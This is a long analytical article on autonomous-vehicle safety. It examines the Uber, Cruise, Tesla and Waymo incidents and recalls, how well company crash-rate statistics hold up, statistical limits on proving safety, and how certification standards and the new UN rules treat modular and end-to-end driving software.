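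The software first placed the pedestrian in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was about 22 metres away. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the human operator to step in, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because its design allowed hard braking only if that would prevent the crash. The car sounded an alert, planned a gentle slowdown and hit her at 39 mph.

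The lost history probably mattered more than the delay. If the car had braked as soon as 1.2 seconds remained, within the same limits, it would still have hit at about 35 mph. Those limits caused much of the harm. According to police, the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g at that spot, enough to stop it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking had no such limits, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two sources. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This is fairly direct support for an independent safety check. *NTSB report on Über fatal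 accident in Tempe*, a post by PBL to a safety engineers' mailing list, noted that Uber's classes also left no place for a rule to avoid anything on a collision course, whatever it was.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was looking down towards where she had put her phone for about five of the six seconds before the crash, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. In the automated system, sensing worked but classification was unstable, and the interface between tracking and prediction allowed that instability to cause a fatal error.

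Supporters of end-to-end learning can fairly cite the Uber crash as a case where engineers discarded information the planner needed. But investigators could find the fault because each module left readable data, and Uber fixed it by keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changes. Nobody knows whether an end-to-end network trained on the same roads would have braked, since people rarely cross where the crash happened.

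### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's recall notice of November 2023, which covered 950 vehicles, attributes the second movement to the collision-detection software. It classified the impact as a side collision, which made the car pull out of traffic. The engineering firm Exponent, in an analysis commissioned by Cruise's lawyers, reported that the woman's legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The car's software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

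The perception system wrongly estimated what the car had hit and where the woman was, and the rule for what to do next made the error far worse. Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape along the door, but it should require strong evidence that nobody is under the car. Waiting for a remote operator would have caused some traffic delay. As in the earlier example of the dark shape in the lane, the software acted on its most likely interpretation when it should have weighed the consequences of being wrong.

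### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) drives the car under a human driver's supervision and perceives the road only through cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility in October 2024. When NHTSA closed that first stage in March 2026, its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA then opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars and added six more incidents for study. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

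NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to detect when conditions such as fog impair its cameras, and fails to warn the driver in time. In the crashes it reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, and in each FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception therefore failed, and so did the interface to the driver, who is the safety check in this design. A perception module that outputs its own uncertainty is meant to prevent such failures, although its uncertainty estimates can also be wrong.

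NHTSA's published findings do not establish whether glare hid the car ahead from the camera, in which case no software could have found it, or whether the car was visible in the image and the network missed it. They also do not attribute the crashes to end-to-end software. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla's end-to-end version 12 dates from 2024, so the car was probably running the older software with its hand-written rules.

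In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Answers to other questions would help locate the failures. These questions cover the software version and planned path in each crash, how often the visibility detector is right and wrong, and what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. Concern about needless braking also led Uber to add its delay.

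Tesla had until 12 August to reply, and NHTSA extended the deadline for the question on needless braking to 23 September. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. Tesla says that "direct photon-counting", a way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the problem with glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when the update to the visibility detector had reached customers or which cars had it. By Tesla's analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

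For other Tesla crashes, the public record often contains too little information to diagnose the cause. A Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla's data show driver assistance was engaged, but the details are redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe the same problem with redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The phrase "Autopilot or FSD" in their title does not identify which of the two products was engaged.

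Some complaints suggest a failure to follow traffic rules rather than a failure of vision. NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations with FSD engaged, most of them at intersections. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency is also weighing a petition over alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in active school zones.

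### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's taxis have no driver and carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Few of their reported failures in 2025 and 2026 look like a failure to detect an object.

| Case | Reported behaviour | Probable location of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025–2026 | Slowed or stopped, then passed while the lights were flashing or the stop arm was out | Rule or planning, though perception is possible |
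| Blackout in San Francisco, December 2025 | Stalled at traffic lights that had no power | Rule or planning |
| Child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Hit a girl who had climbed out of a stopped car | Unknown; perhaps prediction or choice of speed |
| Flooded road in San Antonio, April 2026 | Recognised that the water might be too deep, slowed, and drove in | Planning |
| Closed ramps and freeway lanes, 2026 | Drove into construction zones | Unknown; perception, map or planning |
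| Officer directing traffic, 2026 recall | Followed the officer's signals, then had a collision after something hid the officer | Probably memory of the signal |

The details of the flood, the blackout and the child's injury come from a news aggregator, HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), so they deserve some caution.

Waymo's school-bus violations show how hard it can be to repair a rule. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix it had finished installing the month before. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of that fix, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US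 opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is investigating separately.

The cars typically slowed or stopped first, so they had probably detected the bus. The planner may have let the car proceed too early, or perception may have stopped detecting the blinking lights. In at least one incident, a car stopped behind a school bus and drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. Whether that case counts for or against a software architecture depends on whether the remote worker is considered part of the system.

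Driving into closed roads caused the more serious trouble with regulators. HeadTopics reports that Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks in spring 2026. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of the cars in June, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). On 11 November, California barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" after three of them drove into another construction closure, according to HeadTopics' *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

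Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide and filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for hand signals from people directing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. Waymo said that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on the remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

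The hand-signal recall resembles the Tempe crash. When a passing van hides a police officer from view, he is still there and his instruction to wait still applies. Waymo's public statement does not show whether the perception system lost track of the officer or the planner dropped the instruction. In Waymo's jointly trained design, the fault could also lie in learned signals that don't divide clearly into perception and planning.

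### The rates that companies publish

Regulators' documents on these cases list the number of crashes but not the miles driven, so crash rates can't be calculated from them. The available rates come from the companies, and one of those rates has been peer reviewed.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They matched the human figures to the same areas, road types and vehicle types. Tesla's newest figures, which Tesla Mag reported in *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* in October 2026, cover twelve months in North America. In these figures, a "major collision" is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint.

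| Figure | Miles | Result | Comparison group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, peer-reviewed, to January 2025 | 56.7 million, driverless | 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections | Human drivers in the same areas | 87% to 99% |
| Waymo, company claim, 2026 | None reported with the claim | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes | Human drivers | None reported |
| Tesla, company report, October 2026 | 9.48 billion, supervised | One major collision per 6.0 million miles | Teslas driven by hand with active safety aids: one per 2.0 million | 5.7 to 6.3 million miles, worked out from the count |
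| NHTSA, Tesla in poor visibility, 2026 | None | Nine crashes | None | None |

The first row gives the largest reduction in that study, not its overall result. The interval for Tesla is calculated from its 1,579 major collisions, assuming they were independent of each other. With so many collisions, chance contributes little error, and the serious errors come from the comparison.

### Nine times safer than whom?

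Tesla's headline claim is that its cars have a ninth as many major collisions per mile with FSD as the average American car, which Tesla estimates has one every 660,000 miles. Teslas driven by hand with their safety aids on already have about a third as many as the average car, so only the remaining factor of three could be due to FSD. These Teslas are newer than the average car and have automatic emergency braking, and their owners are not typical drivers.

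Even that factor comes from comparing different journeys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with one major collision per million miles in cities and one per 4 million on motorways. If 40% of FSD miles and 80% of manual miles are in cities, FSD has one collision per 1.8 million miles and humans have one per 1.2 million. FSD then appears to go 50% further between collisions only because of where people switch it on. According to Tesla's counter, about 40% of FSD miles so far have been in cities. Tesla also reports six times fewer major collisions off the motorway than the US average, so the mix of roads can't explain the whole gap. Drivers may also prefer to take over in fog or heavy rain.

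Driver supervision makes crash rates even harder to compare. If FSD on its own would crash every 200,000 miles and drivers prevented 29 of every 30 crashes, the fleet would have one crash per 6 million miles. A far better system with less attentive drivers could have the same rate. NHTSA (2025) has objected to Tesla messages that imply the system can operate safely without continuous monitoring, and how well drivers supervise it surely varies with what they believe it can do. Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel, so their crash rate is that of a driverless service with remote help on mapped streets that the company chose. After the San Antonio incident, Waymo stopped serving the roads most likely to flood, a sensible precaution that changes the crash rate without changing the software's ability.

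Tesla and NHTSA also count crashes differently. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before it, whoever was at fault. NHTSA's information request uses a 15-second window, so only NHTSA's count would include a crash in which the driver took control eight seconds beforehand.

The counts may also be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA (2025) had earlier opened an audit of late crash reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection fault that it says it has fixed. In a June 2026 letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's safety statistics misleading and incomplete.

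Waymo's peer-reviewed result is good evidence that its cars crash less than human drivers in the same places. Tesla's figures are weaker evidence that a Tesla with FSD and an attentive driver is safer than one without FSD. Neither result helps much in judging whether a modular, jointly trained or end-to-end design is safer, because the two fleets also differ in many other ways.

### Cameras and lidar are a separate dispute

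Companies can choose sensors and software designs independently, and they have combined them in several ways. People often treat the comparison between Waymo and Tesla as a test of both choices.

| | Separate modules or hand-written planning | Learned from sensors to path |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | Tesla from mid-2021 until version 12 | Tesla since version 12 |
| Cameras with lidar and radar | Uber in 2018 | Waymo (jointly trained); Rivian's planned system |

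Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" at the company's Autonomy Day in April 2019. He argues that people drive by sight and roads are designed for that, so cameras and a good enough network must be sufficient. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, and the fleet then supplies training data. He also argues that extra sensors create conflicts. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to decide which sensor's output to use.

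The argument about sensor conflicts has some merit. In Tempe, the handover from radar to lidar helped erase the pedestrian's tracking history. But a disagreement, like the earlier one between camera and map, is also a reason to slow down. Uber's fix was to change how it combined readings from the same three kinds of sensor.

Waymo fits 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars to each car to reduce the risks of poor visibility, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. Lidar and radar supply their own light or radio waves, so darkness doesn't blind them, and conditions that defeat one sensor may spare another. Tempe supports this side as well. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, whereas she becomes visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before. (NTSB investigators found that people at the site could see much further at night than one of those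 recordings suggests, so a modern camera might have done better.)

Musk has admitted that small, dark animals on grey asphalt are hard for Tesla's cameras to detect at night, Yeniçağ reports. In a private message, he also acknowledged that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no good enough radar existed, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

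Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 comes closest to an experiment on sensors, because the same company changed the sensors on the same models. NHTSA found that complaints of "phantom braking", in which a car brakes with no obstacle ahead, followed the change. Drivers typically reported it in sunshine, with shadows across the road. The reports then fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, according to The Brake Report (2026), although Tesla never restored the radar. Removing the radar therefore probably did harm, and later software probably repaired much of it. But raising the threshold for braking can also stop a car from braking for shadows, and the car may then brake too late for a real obstacle in glare. The answer to NHTSA's question about needless braking should help to show whether that happened.

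### Data that would permit a fair comparison

A fair test of modular against end-to-end software would use the same sensors for both. One company would install the two versions on the same model of car, assigning them to cars at random within the same cities and months. It would publish the miles driven by each version, broken down by road type, speed, weather and light, and every collision above a fixed severity, regardless of fault. To separate the software's effect on safety from that of its human supervisors, the company would also publish every intervention, with a simulation of what the car would have done without it. Serious crashes are so rare that the comparison would have to rely heavily on interventions. A test of sensors would keep the training method fixed and vary whether the network receives lidar.

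For each crash, the company would release the sensor recordings, the objects and free space the software reported, its predictions, the planned path and the commands sent to the brakes. The NTSB had most of this for the Uber car, so people can still debate that crash usefully. With an end-to-end network, investigators would also need the network itself to test whether removing an object changes the planned path.

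NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of this data, including monthly mileage for each driving mode. But the request covers only the period from July 2024, when version 12 was already in use, and doesn't include mileage by software version, road type or weather. If it went back to 2023 and included those details, the data could be used to compare hand-written planning with the end-to-end planning that replaced it, on the same cars with the same cameras. The comparison would be less reliable than a randomised test, since Tesla changed other things at the same time, but most of the data should already exist.

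## How much evidence is enough to certify

In many countries, a manufacturer may sell a new type of vehicle only after a government authority has approved it. The authority's assessor has to decide whether the manufacturer's evidence is good enough, whether the car uses a modular or an end-to-end design. The simplest evidence is a long test drive without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that

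failure rate ≤ 3/n

If a car is driven *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In the United States, road crashes killed about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that its car's death rate is no higher, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. The requirement would rise to about 395 million miles if one person died during the test, and to about 525 million if two did.

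Many good cars would fail a test that required 250 million miles without a death. A car as safe as the average driver would average three deaths over that distance, with only a 5% chance of having none. A car ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8 billion miles at the human rate.

Aviation regulators set a harder target. They expect each kind of catastrophic failure on large airliners to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 342 years of non-stop flying for 1,000 aircraft.

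*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) was the first well-known statement of the problem for cars. They calculated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to GlobalSpec.

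Waymo has since passed 200 million miles without a driver. Even if nobody had died in that distance, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the national average. That average also includes country roads and motorways, where Waymo has driven much less. Waymo needed regulators' permission to drive those miles, so the mileage could not have informed their original decision.

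Injuries provide evidence sooner than deaths because they are about 60 times as common. Roughly 75 people are injured per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury are enough to show that a car is no worse than average. However, a car that causes few minor injuries could still have a rare fault that kills.

Near misses are more common still. The European Commission tested some measures of them on recorded human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises international working papers on vehicle rules. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But the gap almost always shrinks before one car hits another, so this result does not show that a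 fleet with fewer close gaps will have fewer deaths.

### Two channels and a shared cause

Engineers can try to shorten the test by dividing the system into channels. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and the car crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the car crashes once in 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours. Proving this rate by testing the complete car would take 300 million hours without a crash, but proving the failure rate of one channel takes only 30,000 hours without a failure, and both channels can run on the same drives.

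Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures comes from something that disables both, like the fog in the earlier camera and lidar example. With p for the failure rate of one channel, the rate of joint failures is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail once in | Part of joint failures due to common causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours | None |
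| 0.1% | 9.1 million hours | 91% |
| 1% | 990,000 hours | 99% |
| 10% | 100,000 hours | 99.9% |

Once common causes account for most joint failures, making either channel more reliable in other ways hardly helps.

Measuring β uses up the time the argument was supposed to save. By the rule of three, to show that β is at most 1%, engineers need 300 failures of one channel during which the other kept working. At one failure in 10,000 hours, collecting them takes 3 million hours. Common causes add no more than one joint failure in 100 million hours only if β is at most 0.01%. Showing that takes 30,000 such failures, or 300 million hours, as long as testing the complete car.

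Mobileye relies on this argument for its redundant lane systems, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua used a version of it to defend separately tested parts. ISO 26262 similarly lets designers meet a requirement at level D, the strictest, with two parts developed to level B, provided they show that the parts are sufficiently independent. They do so mainly by analysis, looking for shared sensors, power supplies and software. For learned channels, they should also look for shared training data, since two networks trained on the same recordings can fail on the same unfamiliar scene.

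A single end-to-end network counts as one channel, but its developer can add a second, such as a lidar check that can stop the car. NVIDIA runs a complete classical system alongside its end-to-end one. With a second channel, an assessor could accept weaker evidence for the network, but only to the extent that the developer can rule out causes that would make both channels fail together.

### What an update does to old evidence

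A long test is evidence about the software version running at the time. Suppose a fleet covers 5 million miles a week and receives a new version every eight weeks. Each version drives 40 million miles, enough to show only that its death rate is below 7.5 per 100 million miles. Waymo's 200 million miles also come from many versions, so adding them together assumes that the updates did not make the car more dangerous.

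The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a recommendation on updates to AI software in 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), these updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. Deciding what counts as significant is difficult, and GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the matters the forum's experts still have to work on.

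With separate modules, a company can keep its test results for the parts it has not changed, but its results for the complete car may no longer hold. If a new sign detector recognises speed limits earlier, the car slows earlier, so its lane camera takes pictures at different positions and speeds. Engineers therefore must repeat some closed-loop tests.

In a jointly trained system, adding new road-sign data can also change how the network finds lanes, unless engineers freeze the layers it uses for that. Retraining an end-to-end network can change its response to any input. Its developers can still compare the old and new versions on recorded drives and focus on the moments when the two give different commands.

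Suppose the two versions differ once in 10,000 miles, and the company wants the update to add no more than a tenth of the human death rate. Then at most about one in 83,000 of those differences can lead to a death, and to show this the company needs to observe 250,000 of them without a death. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week records only 500 a week. The company would have to generate the rest in simulation, so the assessor would also need evidence that the simulator is realistic. A company with a modular design can make the same comparison, and it also has the results of its separate module tests.

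### What the standards require

No company can drive far enough before release to show safety by driving alone, so standards combine several kinds of evidence. Many standards use a *safety case*, a structured argument that links a claim, such as "this car is safe enough on these roads", to the evidence for it.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in glare. Engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, then try to shrink the two hazardous groups. Under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, developers derive requirements for the AI system and its training data from the vehicle's safety requirements. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous vehicle but lets the developer choose the architecture.

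The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning in aviation. Developers following it trace requirements from the aircraft system to the learned component and its training data. The paper covers only systems that assist a pilot or share tasks with one, so it does not offer a route to approval for an aircraft that flies itself.

| Document | Published | Main form of evidence | How an end-to-end controller could comply |
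|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Analysis of weaknesses in parts, and of the vehicle's remaining risk | Test the complete car in hazardous situations, though the cause of a failure may stay unclear |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Traceable requirements for the AI system, within a safety argument | Treat the complete network as the AI system and write its requirements as driving behaviour |
| UL 4600 | 2020, third edition 2023 | A safety argument for the complete vehicle | Argue from behaviour in tests, monitoring on the road and a separate safety check |
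| EASA concept paper | 2024 | Traceable requirements for the learned component | Hard, because the requirements for one network would cover the whole flying task |

Engineers can write requirements for how the car behaves, but these requirements are broad. A pedestrian detector might have to find a person at 40 metres in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. The matching requirement for an end-to-end car is that it avoids people who step into the road, and engineers have to specify the speeds, distances, weather and other traffic for which this must hold.

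### The United Nations rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that sets vehicle standards, approved two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes them as identical sets of rules under two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Japan and EU members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries in a wider group, including the United States and China, can each choose to use.

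As of late 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027.

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task under defined conditions, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. They exclude driver assistance, such as Tesla's supervised system. Manufacturers must show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety case, an audited safety management system, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. After release, they must monitor their cars and report significant safety events.

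The comparison with a careful driver is stricter than a comparison with the national average, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, the 250 million miles become 500 million. But the rules don't require a company to show by mileage that its cars match a careful driver. The law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft contains no single performance figure a car must reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

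This gives assessors a great deal of discretion, and they may have to begin without agreed guidance, because a document on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to expect is due for adoption in March 2027, after the earliest date the regulation could take effect. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September the United Kingdom also identified requirements for which the regulation has no specific assessment provisions.

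The EU's type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, relies heavily on traffic scenarios to assess them. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, warns in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that manufacturers may tune their cars to known scenarios, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until July 2027.

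### Neutral rules and unequal costs

Some official advice fits modular designs better. The ITF wants authorities to evaluate localisation, scene understanding, path planning and control separately, as well as the car's overall behaviour. An end-to-end network may have no separate path planner to evaluate. The ITF also recommends that developers design AI systems to explain how particular inputs lead to particular decisions. France similarly called transparency the basis for trust in AI in a 2022 debate, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

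The UN group working on these rules discussed end-to-end driving in July 2026, and in October Japan proposed that the group first identify the problems, then discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and finally amend the rules. Japan's paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says such systems respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps. It also lists concerns that their decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash.

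GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that OICA, the international carmakers' association, and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, told the forum that the present approach, regulation based on a safety case, keeps safety high and leaves room for innovation. The proposed mandate for the next phase would require new proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through a company's processes for data, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid AI tests for each product and reapproval of every model update. It would help end-to-end developers most, because they can reuse less of their old evidence after retraining a network.

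The UN text permits both designs almost equally, but the work needed to meet it differs between them. For example, a team might claim that a car travelling at 13 metres per second stops for a pedestrian ahead. With half a second to react and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres. A modular team can test its detector beyond that distance on 30,000 independent recorded pedestrians and, if it misses none, claim a miss rate of at most one in 10,000. The team can then calculate that the car stops in time, though it still needs closed-loop tests for errors that persist or grow. An end-to-end team has to run all 30,000 encounters in a closed loop, because each command changes the next image. For a jointly trained system, an assessor could accept the modular evidence if the team also shows that the plan depends on the detector's output and repeats the detector test after each round of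 joint training.

An assessor who doubts any of this evidence could still approve a small fleet. In a year, 100 cars driving 50,000 miles each would cover 5 million miles. The expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.06 at the average human rate and 0.6 at ten times that rate. A year without injuries would be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse than average, and the authority could then allow more cars. This works for every design, as long as the company does not replace the software during the year.
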